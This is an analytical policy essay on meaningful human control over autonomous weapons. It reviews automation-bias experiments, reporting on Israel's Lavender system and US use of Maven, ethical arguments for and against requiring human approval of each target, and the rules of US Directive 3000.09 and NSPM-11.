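Suppose a commander spends an hour planning before the same drones take off. The commander limits them to attacking tracked armoured vehicles on four kilometres of road, for 30 minutes, after surveillance has shown no houses or civilian traffic there. The operator spends the same amount of time on 240 separate proposals, but the commander can use the hour to ask who lives nearby and whether friendly troops are about to use the road.

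The weakness of this approach is that the information gets old. A car driving at 50 kilometres an hour from a village five kilometres away would reach the road in six minutes. A 30-minute limit therefore can't keep civilians out, although the limit on target type helps if the software reliably tells cars from armoured vehicles. Half an hour may be a cautious limit in a desert, but even two minutes may be too long on the edge of a town.

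Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, recommends using time, geography and discernment to judge whether a weapon meets the standard. These factors suit control through limits set in advance. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* objects that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same disagreement among legal scholars. Some think following NATO's targeting procedures beforehand is enough, while others want a person to start each attack close to the time it happens.

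The two kinds of control work better together. If the commander's limits cut the proposals from 240 an hour to 24, the operator has two and a half minutes for each, enough time to watch a vehicle's movements or ask a nearby unit about it. Advance limits can therefore make human approval more useful, even if they are a poor replacement for it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Whether approval catches mistakes also depends on how people respond to a computer's advice. In the largest military-themed experiment on this, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from their wings and tails.

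After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing and training, and whether it was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a little more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in the software. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI more than error. Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst, which suggests that people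 don't defer only to machines.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

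Those percentages understate the risk when the AI is wrong, because they seem to include trials in which it was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated error rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. They suggest that military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets had also done much better during practice, getting 77 per cent right against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but perhaps not for all the differences that produced them.

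Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This comparison is less convincing because the public's 1,592 trials probably include those of people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. That total is close to the 1,560 trials expected from 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions.

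A human check helps only if people can tell which of the machine's answers to doubt. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overrode it. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews made the opposite mistake and trusted a system that was wrong.

Other experiments have found stronger effects. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in two simulations. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

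Expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

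*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a broader review, gives some reason for optimism. It found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the others used online workers with little reason to try hard. But the radiologists were also experts at a familiar task, so an army can't assume that its specialists will be immune.

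Asking operators whether they trust the software probably won't reveal much. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of military cadets, nobody advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. People may sincerely distrust a computer's morals and still defer to it about what a blurred shape is.

The effect of time pressure is also uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Having only fifteen seconds prevents some checks, but it may not make every operator trust the system more.

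These error rates allow a rough estimate for the operator with 20 drones. If a tenth of the 240 hourly proposals are wrong, the operator has 24 mistakes an hour to catch. An operator who erred as often as the cadets would approve about two of them, or one wrong attack every half hour. One who erred as often as the public would approve about four, and one who erred as often as the very experienced radiologists would approve 13. Nobody in these experiments was doing the operator's job, so the range matters more than any one number.

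### What is known about Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, became the best-known example of hurried human approval. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

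The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts say that intelligence staff used the system in work on suspected militants, but they differ on whether it in effect recommended whom to kill and how carefully people checked.

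Kahn and colleagues say that Lavender and another system, Gospel, generate targeting recommendations, a description closer to the press account. But they call the early reports that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

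That explanation shifts the problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose a commander lets officers act on any name the system rates as 90 per cent likely to be a militant. If the ratings are accurate, up to one in ten of the people rated at that threshold will not be militants, however long an officer looks at the same data. The commander who set the threshold may be clearly responsible under the tracing condition, but that doesn't settle whether the threshold was lawful or whether the officers had enough independent information to catch the errors.

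The number of seconds is still disputed, so Lavender is weak evidence of how fast people approved targets. It is better evidence that an investigation needs to examine the threshold as well as the final approval.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States used Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the target-detection software that American forces had used in Somalia. Kahn and colleagues cite a March 2026 Bloomberg report that US Central Command used the system extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They call the system a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

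This is a press account of how the staff worked. Official policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that doesn't show what people did. Neither source gives the time an officer spent on each target, how often officers rejected the software's suggestions, or how many of those suggestions were wrong. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether Maven gave commanders more time to think or just more targets to approve.

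According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, each target got about a hundredth of the staff time. This reduction is harmless if the software replaced people who were copying coordinates between computers, but dangerous if some of the people it replaced would have noticed that a building was a school.

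The reports on Iran describe people making the decisions, so they don't show that the United States used autonomous weapons there. They also show that the supervision problem extends beyond drones. A commander who receives suggestions faster than anyone can check them has the same difficulty as the operator with 15 seconds.

### Is the standard too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want to make the standard more precise, similarly complained in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even its supporters disagree about what it demands. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that people don't always specify whether they want control over the weapon, its critical functions or each individual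 attack.

The operator with 20 drones has control over the weapons, because he or she can recall any of them at any moment, but it is doubtful that the operator has control over each attack. A government could therefore claim to meet the standard under the first reading while failing it under the third.

Supporters can answer that humanitarian law already depends on words that need judgement. "Excessive" civilian harm has no numerical definition, but armies train officers to apply the proportionality rule, and courts can decide clear cases. The comparison is fair, though it works only if states agree on what humans must control. Article 36 specifies individual attacks, and the Red Cross limits include things an inspector can measure. How much information is enough will probably remain vague, because the amount needed differs between a ship at sea and a drone over a market.

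### Can people keep control at machine speed?

A ship's crew may have five seconds to stop a missile, so the missile could sink the ship if a person had to approve each shot. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* also cites research showing that some AI-enabled weapons already work so fast that their human controllers feel overwhelmed.

Under Horowitz and Scharre's account, the ship's defensive system can count as being under meaningful human control. They counted at least 30 countries with similar supervised systems. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the systems on, and monitor them so that they can switch them off. The target is usually a missile, the area is small, and the danger lasts minutes. Many of these systems would also fit within the Red Cross limits for similar reasons.

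In attacks on lorries far behind the front, by contrast, the attacker often chooses the speed. Grounded Curiosity argues that armies may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. An army could give the operator five drones instead of 20, which allows a minute per proposal, or have the drones keep circling until someone answers.

Both options have drawbacks. Fewer drones find fewer targets, and a circling drone may lose its radio link or get shot down. An army that is losing a war will find it hard to accept these drawbacks if its enemy doesn't. This may lead armies to give up control, but it doesn't show that a 15-second approval is meaningful.

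### Is existing law enough?

In 2013, the British government opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that humanitarian law was already sufficient to regulate them. Horowitz and Scharre raise the same objection by asking what problem an additional requirement solves if a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians and its use is proportionate.

On one view, meaningful human control requires accountability after a malfunction. An autonomous weapon that follows every rule when it works could still attack a bus because of an error that no one expected. The commander would not have chosen the bus as a target, and the programmer would have had no part in the decision to fight there. Existing law can punish a commander who knew this was likely, but there may be nobody to punish if that knowledge was spread among several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition addresses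 this before the attack by requiring one person who understands both the weapon and their own responsibility.

Article 36 replied that existing rules don't explicitly require meaningful human control over each attack, and that Britain had interpreted them in its doctrine note as permitting attacks without any human authorisation. If Britain thought such attacks were illegal, Article 36 argued, it should support a treaty that said so. If it thought they were legal, its promise of human control had no basis in international law, which was all the more reason to create one.

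Britain is right to object that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. A commander who sends drones into a crowded town without checking who is there may be breaking the rule on precautions. But that rule doesn't specify how long an operator needs for each proposal or how many drones one person may supervise. Two armies could both claim to follow it even if one gives its operators 15 seconds and the other five minutes.

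## Arguments for and against requiring human control

Requiring human control would make some weapons slower, and it might not save any civilians. Supporters of the requirement therefore have to show that a human decision either matters for its own sake or leads to fewer deaths, while opponents have to explain why an army should be free to use weapons without a human decision.

Two imaginary strikes help separate the arguments. In both, an enemy ammunition lorry stops at a crossroads with a civilian car behind it. A drone's missile destroys the lorry and kills the two people in the car.

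In the first strike, an officer at a distant base sees both vehicles on a screen, decides that the lorry is important enough to justify the danger to the car, and orders the attack. In the second, a commander has sent the drone to attack military lorries along that road and set a limit on expected civilian deaths, and the drone's software picks this lorry. The target and the deaths are the same, so if the second strike is worse, it must be because of how the decision was made.

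### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argued that here nobody fairly could:

1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
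2. The programmers are not responsible, because they may have warned the army about the weapon's limits and cannot predict what a learning machine will do.
3. The commander is not responsible, because she did not control the machine's choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The third premise is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer took that risk. He thought officers were responsible in the same way for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. He sees a gap in responsibility only when a machine has enough goals and learning of its own that its orders no longer determine what it does. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control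 fully but too immature to blame.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use a comparison with child soldiers to argue that people can be responsible for killings by machines they don't control. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller consider Kony clearly responsible for the people those children killed. They argue that launching a machine nobody can control is negligent in the same way as giving a weapon to someone who can't be trusted with it.

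The law on command responsibility is narrower than this moral point. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, noted in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that it covers only crimes a commander knew or should have known about. He questioned whether commanders would understand the software well enough for this standard to apply. But lawmakers can change the rule, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that several legal doctrines already cover people who direct the harmful acts of others.

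Simpson and Müller also reject the first premise, at least if it means that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. Suppose engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard, and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it and kills people. Perhaps nobody is at fault. For weapons, public authorities would set a "tolerance level" for how reliably a weapon must avoid civilians. Engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which the level was set. If everyone did so, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, with nobody to blame.

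Sparrow also allows for accidents. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a weapon is predictable enough for anyone to set a standard for it.

Another proposal is to settle beforehand who is responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. This would give victims' families someone to hold to account, and it answers Sparrow's worry about punishing an officer who never agreed to the risk. But accepting responsibility wouldn't make the volunteer guilty of an error that nobody could have foreseen.

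At the crossroads, the officer answers for the first strike. The commander answers for the second if she knew that the software often misses people in parked cars, and the manufacturer does if it hid this from her. The strikes differ in whether someone is to blame only if nobody could have known about the error. Even then, requiring a human order may not make blame easier to assign. Sparrow notes that the same problem arises when a pilot relies on a computer's description of the target, and it would also arise if the officer's screen had labelled the car as empty. His argument is therefore a better reason to test weapons and make someone responsible for their known faults than to have a person approve each shot.

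### Death by algorithm

Heyns also asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if this would save lives overall. His argument, in outline, is:

1. Killing a person is acceptable only if another person has decided to do it and taken on the moral cost of that death.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses its target, no person has done this for the individual it kills.
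3. Such a killing therefore wrongs its victim, even if the victim is an enemy soldier and a lawful target.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Heyns cites, argues that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision and concludes that any killing without one is arbitrary. Human Rights Watch argues, in a report quoted by Common Dreams, that the concern about dignity would remain even if the weapons never produced a wrong outcome. On this view, the second strike is worse than the first, and would still be worse if the car had been empty, because of the lorry driver.

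Armies routinely violate the first premise. An artillery crew that shells a wood doesn't know who is in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow takes this objection seriously in *Robots and Respect*, although he supports a ban. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, an attacker must treat the enemy as a person. If a robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the commander and the people the robot kills. It is then hard to see why firing a cruise missile at map coordinates would respect the people it kills if using an autonomous drone would not.

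Heyns can answer the objection about mines, because he counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons for banning them. He can't say the same of artillery, which every army uses lawfully. A more promising reply is that a person can show mercy. The officer might have noticed a child's face in the car window and waited, whereas software that follows its limits never shows more restraint than they require. But people can also be cruel, and if the officer had fired partly because he hated the people in the car, his strike would have shown them less respect than the machine's.

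Sparrow ultimately relies on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for the dead. The duty to avoid contempt applies in every society, even though societies differ on what counts as contempt. He argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill as contemptuous, and that this is enough to justify a treaty. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like. The public could get used to autonomous weapons, as it has to long-range missiles, and the argument would then lose its force. Sharkey (2018) also points out that other weapons compromise dignity, and advises opponents not to rely on the dignity objection alone.

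The argument is more persuasive in policing, because officers must judge each person individually. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that Heyns called using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Human Rights Watch (2025) adds that the mere threat of such weapons could frighten people away from protests.

### Wars without risk to one's own soldiers

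1. The fear of losing soldiers discourages governments from going to war.
2. Autonomous weapons reduce this fear by taking soldiers out of danger.
3. Governments that have them will therefore start more wars, and more people may die in total.
4. States should therefore require human control.

The third step is plausible but unproven. Heyns points out that total casualties could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if each war killed 30 per cent fewer people and there were 50 per cent more wars, deaths would rise by 5 per cent. The philosopher Erich Riesen objects in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) that people could say the same about any technology that makes fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be a special case.

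Heyns thinks unmanned weapons differ from armour, which only reduces a soldier's risk. When one side faces no danger at all, he doubts that the one-sided killing should still be called "war". He also rejects the claim that unmanned weapons simply replace ground troops, because if the public would never support an invasion, the alternative may be to use no force.

The argument is weakest at its last step, because requiring human control wouldn't put any soldiers back in danger. The officer at the distant base is as safe as the commander who sent out the autonomous drone, so on this argument the two strikes are equally bad. Sparrow, who shares the worry, says it also applies to remotely piloted weapons.

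Autonomy may still add something by letting armies use more drones at once. Remotely piloted drones need satellite links and trained crews, and Sparrow notes that this limits how many an army can fly at the same time. A government with 100 pilots could launch thousands of drones that fly and attack by themselves. That is a reason to limit the number of drones or require a legislature to approve their use abroad, but only a weak reason to require a person to choose each target.

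### Machines that obey the law better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the opposite view. His case, as set out in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, comes to this:

1. The right standard for a machine is the conduct of the soldiers it would replace, not perfection.
2. Soldiers often break the law of war out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
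3. Engineers could build machines that lack these emotions, have better sensors and hold their fire when unsure, since a machine need not protect itself.
4. Using such machines would therefore save civilians.

Arkin supports the second premise with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by needlessly damaging their property or by hitting or kicking them. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

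These figures are disturbing, but they describe troops who met Iraqis face to face. The officer in the crossroads case watches a screen and has no reason to fear the lorry. He could still misread what he sees, as the Americans did in Kabul, so Arkin's point about human bias applies more strongly here than his point about fear.

The third premise is about what engineers *could* build, as Arkin acknowledged. His list of "daunting problems" included telling combatants from civilians and turning the law into something a computer can apply, and he wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

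Sparrow thinks machines could become reliable, perhaps more reliable than people, against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a confined area with few civilians. He is much more doubtful about cities. He also gives two cases that would be difficult almost anywhere: a badly wounded soldier who looks like one lying in ambush, and a crippled warship whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat.

There is also a dispute about the first premise. Sparrow argues that when innocent lives are at stake, the standard may have to be perfection. An army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by saying that others kill three. Simpson and Müller instead require that the weapons expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. Their standard seems better for honest mistakes, since no army could meet Sparrow's,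 but his is right about negligence.

Their second condition causes a problem for Arkin. Suppose officers kill 30 civilians in every 1,000 strikes on lorries and an autonomous drone kills 20. The drone looks better, but the officers might kill only 15 if they had the same software to warn them about civilians. A fair test therefore has to include people who use the software as well as people who don't. It also has to cover many attacks, because a single pair of strikes with the same toll can't show which method is safer.

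### The duty to protect soldiers

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who has taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted drones. Riesen extends the reasoning to autonomous weapons:

1. A state fighting a just war must not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk.
2. Autonomous weapons can do the same job at less risk to them.
3. The state must therefore use these weapons, unless there is a stronger moral reason not to.

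Strawser himself rejects this extension. According to Riesen, Strawser found the objections to autonomous weapons strong enough to override the duty. He told UConn Today, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

The second premise is also doubtful if the alternative is a remote pilot. A pilot at a distant base is already safe, so handing his decision to software can't save his life. A crew that flies small drones from near the front might be safer with autonomous ones, because it could leave as soon as it had launched them.

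Riesen answers that soldiers also risk trauma and guilt. He compares a lone commander who decides on a strike that will kill three civilians with a panel of 11 people who vote on it. Even if both would make the same mistake, he prefers the panel, because he thinks it is better for many people to bear a little blame than for one person to bear a great deal. He argues that autonomous weapons would likewise move blame from young soldiers to companies, governments and the bodies that set the rules.

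At the crossroads, this gives some reason to prefer the second strike, since no officer has to remember choosing to endanger the car. But spreading the blame can also make people careless. Riesen replies that spreading it can't affect how the weapon behaves. It can still affect the people who build the weapon. An engineer who expects to bear a hundredth of the blame may not stay late to find out why the software fails to detect parked cars.

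The duty applies only to just wars, and Riesen requires the weapon to follow the law at least as well as existing systems with a human in the loop. Simpson and Müller argue that an army may not protect its own soldiers by increasing the danger to the other side's civilians.

### Losing to a state without such rules

1. A weapon that waits for human approval is slower, and it fails when the enemy cuts its radio link.
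2. An army that requires approval will therefore lose to one that doesn't.
3. No state should have to accept defeat for the sake of such a rule.
4. States should therefore not require human control.

The first premise is often true. If the enemy had jammed the crossroads, only the second strike could have happened. The second premise is too general. Speed is vital to a ship under missile attack but much less so to an army hunting lorries, which could lose some of those strikes to jamming without losing the war.

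Sparrow accepted in 2007 that once one country had weapons that needed no oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow, but he concluded that a global treaty may be the only way to stop them. Each country may want the weapons if its rival has them and still prefer that neither does. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* describes a broader disagreement between people who think security depends on having the latest weapons and those who think it depends first on respect for law.

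Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as evidence that states can agree to give up a useful weapon. The evidence is mixed, because the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave. A requirement for human control would also be harder to verify than a landmine ban, since inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but an army could remove the need for human approval with a software update. The competition argument is therefore a serious objection to one country binding itself alone, but a weaker one to a verifiable treaty that its rivals also join.

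### Which arguments support a ban

| Argument | Does it separate the two strikes? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Only if nobody could have foreseen the error | A ban on unpredictable weapons; limits on the rest |
| Dignity | Yes | A ban on weapons that choose people to kill |
| Easier wars | No, because both sets of soldiers are safe | Limits on all remote weapons |
| Precision | No, because the toll is the same | Use wherever tests show fewer civilian deaths |
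| Soldier protection | Slightly, in who bears the guilt | Use, if the weapon follows the law as well as people do |
| Competition | No | Exceptions for fast defence; a treaty instead of a one-sided rule |

Only the dignity argument supports a ban no matter how well the weapons perform. Its premise is also the most disputed, and it doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, because missiles carry no people. Someone who rejects the dignity argument can still favour strict limits, because a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict meets neither Simpson and Müller's conditions nor Sparrow's.

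The precision and soldier-protection arguments depend on facts that nobody has established. Heyns puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons, which is reasonable when the people at risk have no say. But he also called for a moratorium on testing them, and without tests nobody could meet that burden. Riesen mainly argues against a ban that would stop research. An army could satisfy much of what both want by running the software on live drone video with no power to fire, and comparing the targets it picks with those that officers choose and with what investigators later find on the ground.

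## United States rules and the dispute over company limits

The United States does not require a person to approve each target an autonomous weapon attacks. The Directive sets a looser standard and requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons. This policy became part of a public dispute in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a supply-chain risk.

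### No human in the loop required

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a "human in the loop," though many people believe American policy does. Requiring a person to approve every target would ban autonomous weapons altogether, whereas the directive sets out how to get one approved.

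A commander can exercise this judgement well before an attack, for example by limiting drones to armoured vehicles on one empty road, and nobody has to approve each target. Whether that is an appropriate level of judgement depends on the weapon and the place. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment.

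This flexibility lets one standard cover both a ship's gun and a drone over a town, but it also makes violations hard to prove. If an autonomous drone hits a bus, the commander can say that an hour of planning was appropriate, and investigators have no fixed minimum to compare it with.

The belief that a human must be in the loop probably persists because the Directive makes weapons with one easier to approve. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, so a developer who wants quick approval has a good reason to leave target selection to a person.

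### Two reviews by senior officials

Most other autonomous weapons need approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must agree each time, supported by a working group of government staff and serving officers. The table lists the main things they check.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
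| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, tactics and training have shown it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Results of such tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
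| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

In the first review, the officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they check that operators can understand the weapon's limitations and know how to switch its functions on and off.

"Fielding" includes any operational use, even of a prototype. The Pentagon therefore can't avoid the second review by describing the wartime use of a few hundred experimental drones as a trial.

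An approval stops applying if the weapon or its use changes substantially. A drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert would probably need both reviews again before being used in a city, because the surroundings and the enemy's countermeasures would be different. This rule guards against the base-rate problem but works less well for frequent software updates. A developer could change the recognition network every week, and the drone might behave very differently by the end of the year even if no single change counted as substantial.

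The Directive doesn't set a maximum error rate either. Officials have to check that the weapon minimises failures, but DoD defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". So one group of officials might accept one mistaken attack in 100, and another only one in 1,000.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

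- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people in them, against very fast or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disabling a drone's electronics.

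The exempt autonomous weapons may target only objects, so a gun that automatically fires at people approaching a base would need both reviews. But objects can have people inside them. The Patriot defends bases against missiles and aircraft while operators supervise it, so it would probably be exempt, even though its mistakes killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

Exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgement standard and go through testing and a legal review. Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Commanders in the field need senior approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. For example, if the Pentagon exempted a drone as semi-autonomous, a commander would need that approval before ordering the crew to let it choose its own targets.

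If there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The Directive sets no time limit on this waiver. A waiver doesn't lift the requirements for testing, human judgement or compliance with the law of war, but fewer people outside the weapon's own programme would check whether the weapon met them.

### Whether any weapon has passed review

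Outsiders don't know whether any weapon has passed both reviews. In July 2026, Just Security found neither reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon nor a direct denial from the Pentagon. Some projects could produce one, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis. Decisions on lethal autonomous weapons have seemed close before. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) linked them to Replicator, an earlier Pentagon programme.

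The lack of news has several possible explanations. Developers may have left target selection to people or used one of the exemptions, so nobody had to request a review. Officials may also have approved a weapon in secret, since the Directive doesn't require them to announce their decisions. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but the reports go to congressional committees.

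### NSPM-11 and the revision of the Directive

NSPM-11, which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum in June 2026, also ordered changes to the Directive. The White House based it on four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff the most advanced AI models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where necessary.
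- **Assurance:** the AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company may be able to disable it or prevent its use.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the Directive in line with these policies, and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, but the Pentagon may have met the deadline, because NSPM-11 doesn't require publication. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the Directive, so they may know more than the public. The 2023 version is still the best public guide to the policy.

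The revision could loosen or tighten the rules. Officials who follow the adoption pillar might treat the two senior reviews as a barrier and shorten them. The assurance pillar supports stricter rules, since the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link, so if the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to each weapon in flight, it would rule out some weapons that officials can approve now.

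The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) to expect a potentially radical change in the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Just Security recommended a smaller revision that would clarify how narrowly an operator has to define a target group and how the rules apply to AI agents that plan attacks.

NSPM-11 also requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if it needs the company for national security, but the agency head must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

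It is unclear whether a company breaks this rule merely by limiting use in its contract. A contract term doesn't give a company the technical ability to switch anything off. But an agency could argue that a company that repeatedly insists on such terms is trying to prevent use by other means, and the memorandum leaves the agency to decide what counts as a pattern.

### Rules that Congress may make law

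The Pentagon can rewrite the Directive on its own, but it would need Congress to change any part that became law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn much of the Directive into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which mostly follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Its supporters were not trying to stop autonomous weapons, since the draft also includes language urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

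The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds details the standard has lacked. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The supervision requirement, read strictly, goes further than the Directive, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after launch. The requirement might outlaw a loitering munition that keeps hunting after jamming has cut its link. The Pentagon would probably argue that a weapon only needs a built-in way for people to intervene, even if the enemy can block it, so the legality of such munitions would depend on the final wording.

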